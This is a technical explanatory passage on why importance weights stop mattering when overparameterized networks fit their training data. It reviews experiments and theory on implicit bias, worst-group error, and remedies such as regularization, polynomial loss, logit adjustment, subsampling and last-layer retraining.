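Xu and colleagues' result for nonlinear networks is weaker. With a vanishingly small penalty on the parameters, the network reaches the same maximum margin under any weights, provided it eventually fits the data and has a suitable form (ReLU units without bias terms, for example). But two networks with the same margin on the training data can classify new images differently, so the weights may still affect predictions.

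### How slowly the weights fade

The limit is a long way off, even in a very simple case. Put one positive example at x = 1 with a weight of 256 and one negative example at x = −1 with a weight of 1. The model's output is ax + b, so the boundary is at −b/a, and the maximum-margin boundary is at 0. With exponential loss, very small steps and a start from zero, the equations have an exact solution:

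a = ½ ln[(1 + 2wt)(1 + 2t)]

b = ½ ln[(1 + 2wt)/(1 + 2t)]

Here t is the number of steps times the step size. The intercept b levels off at ½ ln 256, or about 2.8, while the slope a keeps growing.

| Training time t | Slope a | Intercept b | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.6 | −0.70 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 2.8 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | 12.7 | 2.8 | −0.22 |
| 100,000,000 | 21.9 | 2.8 | −0.13 |

At t = 10,000 the total loss is about 0.0001, but the boundary is still 22% of the way from the middle to the lightly weighted point. The slope would not reach 100 until t was about 10⁴². This is the general pattern Soudry and colleagues describe, in which the loss falls like 1/t while the direction's distance from its limit shrinks only like 1/ln t.

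They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularization. The norm was 13.6 after 50 epochs and 27.5 after 4,000, so a norm of 100 is only an illustration. The theory establishes where training is heading, but not that an ordinary run gets there. Experiments are needed to determine whether the weights lose their effect within a realistic number of epochs.

### Cats, dogs and weights of 256

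In the best-known experiment, Byrd and Lipton trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. Training lasted 1,000 epochs, far longer than usual. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other, with nine random seeds for each. Then they measured how often the networks predicted "dog" on test images of cats and dogs, on images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, and on random noise.

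Early in training, the share of "dog" answers followed the weights. By the end, the two had no clear relation on any of the three kinds of image. Without regularization, the networks' test accuracy was between 80% and 85% under every weighting.

Networks trained with different weights also tended to agree about individual images. For each of 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine networks trained with different random seeds. On average, 82% of the 17 votes agreed on a test image's label. Among single networks with the same weights and different seeds, average agreement was 78%. These figures don't show that the weights matter less than the seed, because a vote over nine networks averages out much of the randomness. The lack of any relation between the weights and the share of "dog" answers is stronger evidence that the weights lose their effect.

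Weights also made little difference when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, since the network could memorize the wrong labels as well. This test addresses the objection that weights should not be expected to matter with the original labels. A photograph of a cat should be classified as a cat under any weighting, so a perfect classifier would be the same for all 17 weightings. Weights should matter more when the labels are uncertain, because they then determine which class the classifier favors for a doubtful image.

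They also tested class imbalance, the most common reason for using class weights. They removed many of the images of one class and reduced the weight of the other class by the same factor. The networks still predicted the larger class too often. Removing images changed the predictions but weighting the remaining ones didn't, as one would expect if the boundary depends on where the examples are.

The effect took longest to disappear when the weights were extreme, and it began to fade only long after the network had reached perfect training accuracy. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that the model labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. People typically fine-tune BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, so a normal run would end while the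 weights still had a large effect.

Even after 1,000 epochs, the weights still had some effect in a residual network with batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of each layer. The effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalization. A penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the effect.

Vo and Truong (2025) repeated much of this on a smaller scale in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*. They trained the same kind of network for 500 epochs, using seven weightings from 128:1 to 1:128 and three seeds. The share of cat and dog images classified as dogs again followed the weights at first, but by about epoch 230 it had converged to one half for all seven weightings. For images from the other eight classes, the share classified as dogs converged to about 0.3. When they made one class up to 16 times as common as the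 other, weighting the loss again failed to correct the imbalance.

Vo and Truong also trained models on two interlocking half-moons of points. With equal numbers in each class, the weights permanently shifted a logistic regression, which can't separate the moons, but not a small neural network, which can. But when one class was ten times as common, weighting still clearly helped the neural network after 10,000 epochs. This is consistent with the theory, because the network may have been far from its limit, but the result shows that being able to fit the data is not enough to make the weights irrelevant. Their covariate-shift task provides no evidence either way, because all the models scored about 50% on the validation data.

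*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) finds the same pattern in a simplified network, where weights help the model learn rare classes sooner but don't change its final solution.

### Larger models do worse on rare groups

Unlike the experiment with class weights on cats and dogs, Sagawa and colleagues' study of overparameterization used datasets that involve a shortcut. They gave every group the same total weight and varied the size of the model. On CelebA, they trained residual networks of different widths. On Waterbirds, they applied between 1 and 10,000 random projections to the features of a fixed, pretrained network and fitted a logistic regression to the results.

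The table gives error rates on the worst group in the test set.

| Dataset | Best small model, reweighted | Models with zero training error, reweighted | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% at every size |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |

Reweighting helped the small models a great deal, but on Waterbirds the best large model was barely better with weights than without them. The average error fell as the models grew.

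The small models did not fit their training data. The best one on CelebA was the narrowest network tested, and it misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group. The large models correctly classified every blond man and every waterbird on land in the training set, yet these groups had the highest test error. The models must have fitted those images using details that didn't carry over to new ones.

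Sagawa and colleagues argue that a large model learns the shortcut instead of the intended concept because the shortcut leaves fewer examples to memorize. They tested this on artificial data, where they controlled the size of the majority groups and the noise in each feature. When 90% of the examples were in the majority groups and the spurious feature (the shortcut) was much less noisy than the core feature (the one that matches the intended concept), worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When they either replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group.

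### Why memorizing a few exceptions is cheap

Finding the largest margin is the same problem as finding the shortest θ that gives every training example a score of at least 1. Memorizing an example makes θ longer, so it counts against a solution.

In the earlier example of 1,000 bird images, the background agrees with the label in 950 images, and the body-shape rule is wrong on 10% of those 950 and 10% of the other 50. Each rule is represented by a feature that adds to an image's score when the rule is right and subtracts from it when the rule is wrong. The coefficients are g for the background feature and h for the body-shape feature. Each image also has a private feature of size 10, which no other image shares and which represents the incidental details of the photograph. The model can use this feature to raise the image's score by any amount δ, which adds (δ/10)² to the squared length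 of θ.

| Background rule | Body-shape rule | Images | Score before memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 855 | g + h |
| Right | Wrong | 95 | g − h |
| Wrong | Right | 45 | h − g |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | −g − h |

Each image's private feature has to make up the difference between this score and 1. The squared length to minimize is therefore g² + h² plus the sum over all images of (1 − score)²/100. The solution is g = 0.60 and h = 0.34.

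This model classifies all 1,000 training images correctly. The details it memorized don't help on a new image, so it follows the background when the background and the body shape point to different labels. Which coefficient is larger depends only on which rule leaves more exceptions to memorize, and here 95 is greater than 45. The size of the private features changes the gap between g and h but not which is larger.

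The weights don't appear in this calculation, so no weight on the 50 disagreeing images would make the model favor body shape. A weight of about 2.1 was enough when the model had to choose a single rule. Discarding majority images does work, because it changes the counts. If fewer than 450 of the 950 were kept, h would be larger than g.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with noisy features and many private features. To fit every example using the spurious feature, the model must have weights whose squared length grows with the number of minority examples. If it uses the core feature instead, the squared length grows with the size of the whole dataset. When there are at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example and the spurious feature has very little noise, the maximum-margin model has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds. In a comparable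 setting, a reweighted model with no private features has a worst-group error below one quarter.

The theorem applies to data that is much more imbalanced than Waterbirds or CelebA. It also assumes that the network relies on the shortcut because the shortcut is less noisy than the intended concept. Sagawa and colleagues note that a network might instead rely on a shortcut because it is simpler, even if a very accurate rule for the intended concept exists. The counting argument would then not apply in this form.

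### Weights that change during training

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that changing the weights during training often doesn't help. Group DRO, for example, can raise a group's weight whenever its loss is high. They define generalized reweighting as any method that gives example i a weight qᵢ(t) at step t, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This covers fixed importance weights, group DRO and most other methods that give more weight to high-loss examples.

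The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss. Each update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η Σ qᵢ(t) (θ(t)·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the step size. Whatever the weights are, the update is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The total change in θ is therefore such a sum as well. If there are more parameters than examples and no input is a combination of the others, exactly one such sum fits all the labels. Any method that drives the training error to zero has to end there.

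For example, let the inputs be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with labels 1 and −1. If θ starts at zero, gradient descent can only make it a multiple of the first input plus a multiple of the second. The only such combination that fits both labels is the first input minus the second, which is (1, −1, 0). Weighting the examples changes the path gradient descent takes from zero, but cannot lead it to other solutions, such as (0, −2, 1).

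Zhai and colleagues extend this to classification and to very wide networks. Every result in the table requires a small step size and linearly independent inputs (for networks, the gradients of the outputs at the start of training must be linearly independent instead). Each example's weight must also converge to a positive constant.

| Model and loss | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
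| Linear, squared loss | None | The same solution as ERM from the same start |
| Wide network, squared loss | Fully connected layers, a smooth activation function, an output layer whose weights start at zero | Predictions approach those of ERM as the width grows |
| Linear, logistic loss | None | The same maximum-margin direction as ERM |
| Wide network, logistic loss | As for the other wide network, plus a parameter penalty that leaves the training error very low | The same predictions as a maximum-margin linear model, except close to its boundary |

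The wide-network results hold because a wide network's parameters barely move from their starting values, so the network behaves almost like a linear model. With logistic loss and no regularization, the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation fails. Zhai and colleagues therefore have no theorem for the most common case, an unregularized network trained as a classifier.

To test the squared-loss theorem, they fitted a linear model to only six handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Group DRO's weights also stabilized during the run, as the theorem requires, but a run on six images is little evidence that they would do so on a large dataset.

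### Training runs outside the theorems

Many real training runs don't satisfy these assumptions. The most important exceptions are runs that end before the model fits its data, such as BERT runs of the usual three or four epochs, and runs whose regularization prevents a perfect fit. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds doesn't contradict the theorem, because regularization prevented a perfect fit in that run. The theorem also doesn't cover models that are too small to fit the data or datasets that contain identical inputs with different labels.

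The wide-network theorems also don't cover convolutional networks, transformers, or networks with the widely used ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner at zero. They describe networks whose features hardly change during training, whereas networks of ordinary width learn new features. The theorems therefore don't rule out that weights could influence which features a network learns early on, and that this effect could last after the network has fitted every example. But Byrd and Lipton's networks had ordinary width and ReLU activations, and the effect of the weights still faded, so the theorems' assumptions are evidently not necessary for the effect to disappear.

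Some choices of weights also break the assumptions. Subsampling gives the discarded examples a weight of zero, and a method that keeps shifting weight between examples may never settle on constant weights. For instance, Ren and colleagues' gradient-alignment rule can give an example zero weight in one batch and a large weight in a later one.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help on some tasks, which they call easy. But they add that in two large benchmark studies of more realistic problems, existing methods didn't significantly improve on ERM even with early stopping. Stopping early can therefore preserve the weights' effect without making the model any better on the target distribution.

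## Training so that the weights keep their effect

Weights lose their effect when a model fits every example, its parameters keep growing, and its loss falls exponentially as the scores rise. Stopping early or penalizing large parameters limits the growth. A different loss removes the exponential fall, and subsampling changes which examples the model has to fit. Each remedy has drawbacks, and which one works best depends on whether the model is large enough to fit its training data.

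### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training while the weights still matter. Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain the weights' early effect with a model small enough to solve exactly. Each training example i has its own trainable vector hᵢ in place of the features a network would compute, and the model's output for that example is Whᵢ, where W is a matrix shared by all examples. Half of the classes are common and half are rare, and each common class has R times as many examples as each rare one. The loss is squared error.

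A singular value decomposition splits the table of correct labels into independent patterns, each with a singular value σ that measures how strongly the pattern is present in the data. With four classes there are three patterns, which separate the two common classes from each other, the common classes from the rare ones, and the two rare classes from each other. If training starts from very small parameters, the model learns each pattern fairly suddenly, at a time proportional to 1/σ. Weights change how fast the model learns each pattern. The table gives the times for R = 10, in arbitrary units.

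| What the model learns to separate | Singular value | Time without weights | Time with inverse-square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two common classes | √R = 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Common classes from rare ones | √((R+1)/2) = 2.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| The two rare classes | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Without weights, the model takes about 3.2 times as long to separate the rare classes as the common ones. With weights proportional to the inverse square root of class frequency, it separates both at the same time, 1/√(R+1). The weighted and unweighted models both eventually fit all the labels, so they reach the same end state. The weights help only if training stops before the unweighted model catches up.

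This is the separate argument for γ = 1/2 in the count-based weights described earlier. How quickly the model learns to separate each class depends on the class's singular value times its weight, and the singular values differ by a factor of √R, not R. By the same formula, full inverse-frequency weights would make the model separate the rare classes 3.2 times sooner than the common ones.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits from MNIST, with 100 images in each of two classes and 10 in each of the other two. Without weights, the network told the common digits apart by step 40, separated common from rare by step 150, and told the rare digits apart at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70, and its test accuracy on the rare digits rose much earlier. The order fits the theory, but the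 weighted run used full inverse-frequency weights, so it doesn't test the square root. The choice of rare digits also mattered, since the weighted network classified 0 and 1 correctly from the start when they were rare but took longer when 2 and 3 were.

The theory covers rare classes but not shortcuts. Its feature vectors have no connection to the images, so it can't predict what the model would do with a new photograph. A bird classifier could learn to separate a rare class early in training, but do so using the background rather than the bird.

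The choice of when to stop training also matters. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, kept the checkpoint with the best weighted validation accuracy, which improved test accuracy on an imbalanced cat-and-dog task and on a small version of CelebA. This requires validation data that represent the target. It can also mean giving up some learning, because no stopping point gets the full benefit of both the weights and further training. Byrd and Lipton point out that test accuracy on the target can fall late in training even while the classifier is still improving, because the effect of the weights is weakening at the same time.

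### Penalizing large parameters

L2 regularization adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. At some point, increasing the norm R = ‖θ‖ raises the penalty by more than it lowers the original loss, so R stays bounded. The extra margin of (ln w)/R that comes with a weight of w therefore never shrinks to zero.

The earlier example has two points, one at x = 1 with a weight of 256 and one at x = −1 with a weight of 1. With a penalty, the boundary settles at a fixed position instead of drifting towards 0.

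| Penalty λ | Final boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 |
| 0.01 | −0.38 |
| 0.0001 | −0.24 |
| None | 0 |

With L2 regularization, a weight's effect also depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. A weight of about 6 with λ = 1 puts the boundary at −0.38, the same place as a weight of 256 with λ = 0.01. Byrd and Lipton object to L2 regularization for this reason. An importance weight comes from the target distribution, but the penalty has nothing to do with the target, and nobody has a rule for setting one from the other. In practice, the designer has to tune both together on validation data.

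Dropout, another common form of regularization, doesn't have this effect. It switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to depend on any one of them. But once the network classifies the training examples correctly with units missing, larger parameters still lower the loss and nothing penalizes them, so dropout doesn't stop the parameter norm from diverging, as Xu and colleagues also explain. In Byrd and Lipton's cat-and-dog experiment, networks with dropout behaved much like unregularized ones, while networks with an L2 penalty did not.

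Vo and Truong found the same difference between L2 and dropout, but only when the training classes were balanced. If that holds more widely, it is a serious limitation, because people mostly use class weights on imbalanced data. On datasets with shortcuts, Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularization lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models but raised their average error. Stronger regularization had little effect on either error in small models, which couldn't fit all of the data even without it.

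Batch normalization also preserved some of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's residual network, but it's unclear why. Networks trained with it still had large parameters in the final layer and produced large scores, so it doesn't seem to work by limiting growth as a penalty does. Byrd and Lipton suspect some other mechanism. Because that mechanism is unknown, batch normalization isn't a dependable way to preserve the weights' effect.

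### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues replace the exponential tail of the usual classification losses with a polynomial one. In the version they tested, the loss for an example with score s is a rescaled logistic loss when s is below 1, and

ℓ(s) = 1/s^α when s is 1 or more

with α usually set to 1. Multiplying 1/s by a weight w gives 1/(s/w). An example with a weight of 256 therefore needs a score 256 times as high as an unweighted example to reach the same loss. Unlike the extra 5.5 it needed under the exponential loss, this ratio doesn't become negligible as scores grow.

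For a linear model and separable data, Wang and colleagues prove that the direction of θ converges to the unit vector u that minimizes

Σᵢ wᵢ/(yᵢ(u·xᵢ))^α

with every example on the correct side. Unlike the formula for the maximum-margin boundary, this one contains the weights. In the two-point example with α = 1, the ratio of the two margins converges to the cube root of 256, or about 6.3, and the boundary settles at −0.73 without any regularization.

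That cube root explains why the best weights in the same paper can be much larger than the importance weights. Wang and colleagues analyze two classes whose examples have so many dimensions that they are nearly perpendicular. The model's θ is then a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and a coefficient cᵢ, and an example's score depends almost entirely on its own coefficient. Minimizing Σ wᵢ/cᵢ for a fixed length of θ makes cᵢ proportional to the cube root of wᵢ. If the majority class has τ times as many examples, and minority examples have weight w while majority examples have weight 1, the majority and minority classes contribute to θ in the ratio τ to w^(1/3), which balances when w = τ³.

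With ten times as many cats as dogs, the importance weight for dogs is 10. Its cube root is only 2.2, so the cats still contribute more than four times as much as the dogs. A weight of 1,000 makes the contributions equal. The importance weight gives an unbiased estimate of the target loss, but this helps little here because many different models can drive both the weighted and unweighted training loss towards zero. Wang and colleagues prove that with weights near τ³, the test error goes to zero as the dataset and the number of dimensions grow together, if the class centers are far enough apart. In the same setting, the maximum-margin model largely ignores the minority class when the imbalance is severe, so its test error is at least 1/8.

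They also trained networks without regularization, continuing after training accuracy reached 100%, and used ten random seeds. One task had ten times as many cats as dogs. The other used 2% of CelebA, with 33 images in the smallest group, and a test set with groups of equal size. Weighted polynomial loss had higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy, the standard loss, in every comparison, by as much as 9%. Raising the importance weights to a power improved accuracy further with the polynomial loss but made almost no difference with cross-entropy.

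The powers were 3/2 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA, the largest that allowed stable training. So the experiments support larger weights in general but don't test the cube in the theorem. The advantage was also smaller when Wang and colleagues stopped training early with both losses. The polynomial loss still did better on cats and dogs, but the difference on CelebA was not clear. Changing the loss may add little for someone who can stop early and has good validation data.

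### Adjusting the logits

A logit is the raw score a classifier computes before converting it to a probability. Instead of multiplying the loss, the designer can adjust the logits inside it. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine three kinds of adjustment in one formula. For an example with score s, the loss is

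ω log(1 + exp(ι − Δs))

where ω is an ordinary weight, ι is an additive adjustment and Δ is a multiplicative one. Each class can have its own values.

At high scores this is close to ω exp(ι − Δs), which equals ω exp(ι) exp(−Δs). An additive adjustment of ι therefore has the same effect as a weight of exp(ι), and that effect fades in the same way. A common choice bases the adjustment on the logarithm of the class's frequency. This choice is correct with unlimited data, but it doesn't change the solution an overparameterized linear model reaches.

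The multiplicative adjustment does change the maximum-margin boundary. If Δ is 1/3 for the minority class and 1 for the majority, a minority example needs three times the score to reach the same loss, however large the parameters get. Kini and colleagues prove that, for a linear model on separable data, the solution approaches the direction of the shortest θ that satisfies

s ≥ δ for minority examples and s ≥ 1 for majority examples

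where δ is the majority's Δ divided by the minority's. Neither ω nor ι appears. In the two-point example, δ = 3 puts the boundary at −0.5, which is three times as far from the minority point as from the majority point.

The drawback of the multiplicative adjustment appears at the start of training, when all the scores are near zero. Each example then pulls on the parameters with strength Δ exp(ι)/(1 + exp(ι)). With no additive adjustment, the minority's smaller Δ gives each of its examples a third of the pull of a majority example, so the multiplicative adjustment initially hurts the class it is meant to help. Additive adjustments can reverse this. With ι = 2 for the minority and −2 for the majority, the pulls are 0.29 and 0.12. Kini and colleagues recommend using both, the additive adjustment to speed up early learning and the multiplicative one to set the final boundary.

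A simulation compared the multiplicative and additive adjustments on linear models of different sizes, using 100 training examples, 10 of them expected to come from the minority class. Once the models had enough features to separate the data, the multiplicative adjustment gave a lower average of the two classes' error rates than the additive one, which did no better than an ordinary maximum-margin model.

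The combined loss has more settings to tune than a single weight, and its accuracy depends heavily on them. When Wang and colleagues tested it on cats and dogs, searching the published range of settings gave a test accuracy of 58.6%. A wider search raised that by 10 points, which put it 2% ahead of their own polynomial loss. On CelebA, the two losses had similar test accuracy, but the polynomial loss was 8% better on worst-group accuracy when they combined each with group DRO.

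### Discarding majority examples

Subsampling can move the maximum-margin boundary because it removes points, whereas upweighting keeps them all. In the earlier model of 1,000 bird images, the coefficients were 0.60 on the background and 0.34 on body shape, whatever the weights. If the designer keeps only 50 of the 950 images in which the background agrees with the label, and body shape is still wrong on 10% of those 50, the coefficients become 0 on the background and 0.40 on body shape. A model that relied on the background would now have to memorize half the dataset, so using the background no longer reduces memorization.

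Sagawa and colleagues tested this on their large networks by subsampling, cutting every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training images in CelebA and 4.6% in Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced set had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the images with weights. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. As the networks grew, the worst-group error fell with subsampling but rose with weights.

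Standard theory can't explain why a model can improve when it loses more than 95% of its data, because fewer examples leave more classifiers that fit them all, and the worst of those is at least as bad as before. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, look instead at the classifier that training produces. On a single feature, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest examples from opposite classes. A larger sample usually reaches further into the tail of its distribution, so the bigger class pushes the boundary towards the smaller one.

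Suppose both classes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their centers are equally far from zero on either side. Among 10,000 majority examples, the one farthest toward the minority class is on average 3.85 from its center. Among 100 minority examples, the corresponding distance is 2.51. The boundary therefore lies on average 0.67 from zero, half the difference, on the minority's side. Keeping only 100 majority examples moves it back to zero on average. If the examples were instead spread evenly between −1 and 1 around each center, the two distances would average almost exactly 1 and 0.98, and discarding data would move the boundary by only 0.01.

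Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that this contrast holds more generally. Subsampling helps when the classes have tails like a bell curve's, and makes no difference when the distributions stop at a sharp edge. They find similar results for imbalanced groups within balanced classes, where the extra majority examples tilt the boundary instead of shifting it. They assume that the training data are separable, and they don't show that discarding examples is harmless when a network still has to learn its features from the data.

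Balancing classes is easier than balancing groups because it requires no labels for the spurious feature, but it can still fail. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) compares three methods on several network architectures. Subsetting, which cuts the larger class to the size of the smaller, did poorly on Waterbirds. Upsampling the smaller class and upweighting it both failed catastrophically on CelebA.

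The group sizes may explain the first failure. Subsetting by class would cut the 3,682 landbirds in Waterbirds to match the 1,113 waterbirds, leaving only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, a minority group that the model needs. On CelebA, the smaller class is blond hair, and upsampling and upweighting give its few men more weight without adding new examples of them. A large network can memorize these men and keep using gender as a shortcut for everyone else, though this may not be the whole explanation.

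The paper proposes mixing the two approaches by discarding part of the larger class, then upsampling the smaller class to make up the remaining difference. With Waterbirds, for example, one could reduce the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds from 3.3 to 2 and then draw both classes equally often. The ratio is one more setting to tune, with subsetting at one extreme and upsampling at the other.

### Weights between the two regimes

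Importance weights work for small models with plenty of data, and lose their effect in models that fit every training example. Many practical cases fall in between. In last-layer retraining, for example, the number of features d can be a sizable fraction of the number of examples n, but the model still can't fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, work out the best class weight for this situation.

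They assume that each class is a round, bell-shaped cloud of points and that the model minimizes squared loss. If the majority class is a share π₋ of the data and the minority a share π₊, the weight on minority examples that equalizes the two error rates is

ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · (d/n)/(2π₊ − d/n)

The first term is the usual ratio of class frequencies, and the second is a correction that grows with the number of features. Rearranging the formula makes it easier to interpret. If the classes have n₋ and n₊ examples, then

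ρ = (n₋ − d/2)/(n₊ − d/2)

The weight that equalizes the two classes' error rates is the ratio of the class sizes after subtracting d/2 from each, where d is the number of features. With 800 majority examples, 200 minority examples and 200 features, the weight is 700/100 = 7, not the usual 4. With 300 features it is 13. At 400 features the denominator reaches zero, and beyond that no weight equalizes the error rates. The minority class then has the higher error rate under every weight, although raising the weight still lowers the minority class's error rate.

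Weighting does better than subsampling here. In the example with 200 features and class centers two standard deviations from the midpoint, their formulas give an error rate of 5.5% for both classes with a weight of 7. Subsampling to 200 examples per class also balances the errors, but at 9.1%, because it raises the ratio of features to examples from a fifth to a half. Sagawa and colleagues got the opposite result because their large networks could fit all the data, so the weights had lost their effect and discarding examples did little harm.

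Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula by refitting the last layer of image networks on small held-out sets. They counted only the directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in a network's features, because most features contribute almost nothing. This gave 3 directions for a hair-texture task on CelebA and 2 for telling airplanes from trucks. With 20 examples, the formula gives weights of about 5.3 and 21.5 for the two tasks, compared with 3.8 and 10.1 from the class frequencies. The larger weights gave clearly better worst-class accuracy at this size, although the results were noisy because some samples had only one or two airplanes. On CelebA with 1,000 examples, where the correction is negligible, the best weight still differed from the formula's, perhaps because the validation and test images differ slightly.

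The formula balances classes rather than groups, and its assumptions prevent it from giving an exact answer for real features. Still, its main lesson is that inverse-frequency weights are probably too weak for fitting a last layer on a small dataset. The maximum-margin limit matters less here because Hill and colleagues found that a retrained last layer approaches it extremely slowly, even when the data are separable.

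### Comparing the remedies

For remedies that keep all the data, a quick way to test whether the weights matter is to train two models using very different data weights and compare their predictions. If the predictions are nearly the same, the weights have lost their effect. The table lists more specific signs of failure.

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Ends training before the weights fade | Some learning is left unfinished, and choosing the time takes validation data from the target | Minority accuracy peaks, then falls back before the rest of the model is accurate |
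| L2 regularization | Keeps the parameters from growing | Higher average error in large models, and a penalty to tune along with the weights | Weights have no effect (penalty too weak), or training accuracy is poor in every group (too strong) |
| Polynomial loss | Makes a weight change the ratio of margins | Weights may need to be far above the importance weights, which can make training unstable | The loss jumps around, or minority error stays high at the largest stable weight |
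| Multiplicative logit adjustment | Sets a larger margin for the minority | Several sensitive settings, and slower minority learning at first | Minority loss rises early and doesn't recover |
| Subsampling | Removes the points that favor the shortcut | Most of the data may be lost | Accuracy drops in every group, or varies widely with the choice of subset |
| Corrected last-layer weights | Raises the weight to allow for the number of features | Requires an estimate of how many features matter | Minority error stays higher however large the weight |

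## Whether reweighting changes the learned features or only the final layer

Most neural network classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor turns an image x into a list of numbers z, its features, and a final linear layer turns the features into a score, w·z + b. Example weights could change which features the extractor computes, or only how much the final layer relies on each one. If they mostly change the final layer, training the network normally and then refitting that layer would give the same benefit with less computation.

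### Two explanations for a shortcut

Suppose a bird classifier often mislabels waterbirds pictured on land. It may never have learned to recognize birds by their bodies, because the background was enough to label most of the training images. Or it may have learned both the body and the background, but its final layer gives the background too much weight. The errors on test images look the same either way, but only the first problem requires changing how the whole network trains.

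Last-layer retraining can distinguish a model that hasn't learned the intended features from one whose final layer doesn't use them. The method freezes the feature extractor and fits a new final layer on bird images in which the background doesn't predict the label. The new layer can only combine existing features, so if it does well on every group, those features must contain information about the bird's body in a form that a linear layer can use. A bad result is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing, it may be in a form that no linear layer can use, or the balanced set may be too small for the new layer to learn to use it.

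A feature that a new layer can read in this way is decodable, but the original model may not have used it. For example, suppose a model has two features, a and h, where a is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and h is +1 for a waterbird's body and −1 for a landbird's. The model answers "waterbird" when the score 3a + h is positive. A waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the model gets it wrong. The body doesn't change the answer on either background, and worst-group accuracy is 0%. But a new final layer with coefficients 0 for a and 1 for h would be right every time, so h is perfectly decodable. On a plain grey background, where a is 0, even the old layer would be right.

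Testing whether a model uses a feature requires changing that feature, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the output changes. Retraining the final layer only shows what a different final layer could do.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this test into a training method called deep feature reweighting. The name refers to reweighting the features, not the examples. The steps are:

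1. Train the whole network with ERM on the training set, without weights or group labels.
2. Freeze the extractor, discard the final layer, and compute the features of a held-out set with group labels.
3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of this balanced set. An ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each coefficient, sets many coefficients to zero.
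5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the coefficients to get the new final layer.

The second stage has only one setting to tune, the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracies from Kirichenko and colleagues, who used the validation set as the held-out set and took the group DRO results from earlier work.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Deep feature reweighting, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Deep feature reweighting, average |
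|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, deep feature reweighting, which refits only the final layer, does about as well as group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. The comparison isn't quite even, because deep feature reweighting fits that layer on the validation images, while group DRO uses them only to choose settings. Average accuracy falls because it reflects the training mixture, in which the shortcut helps.

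In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues tested the original networks without refitting them. They made versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on their usual background, trained a network on each, and tested the networks on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
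|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The network in the last row was trained without waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, but it still recognized birds on a grey background almost as well as the other networks did. The researchers also found that a network's output for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and the background separately, much like the score 3a + h.

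This is consistent with the earlier argument that no weighting can replace a missing example, because the new final layer still needs images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The feature extractor apparently didn't need them, but all these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many images of birds. They may have been able to recognize a bird's body before training on Waterbirds began.

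### Whether robust training improves the features

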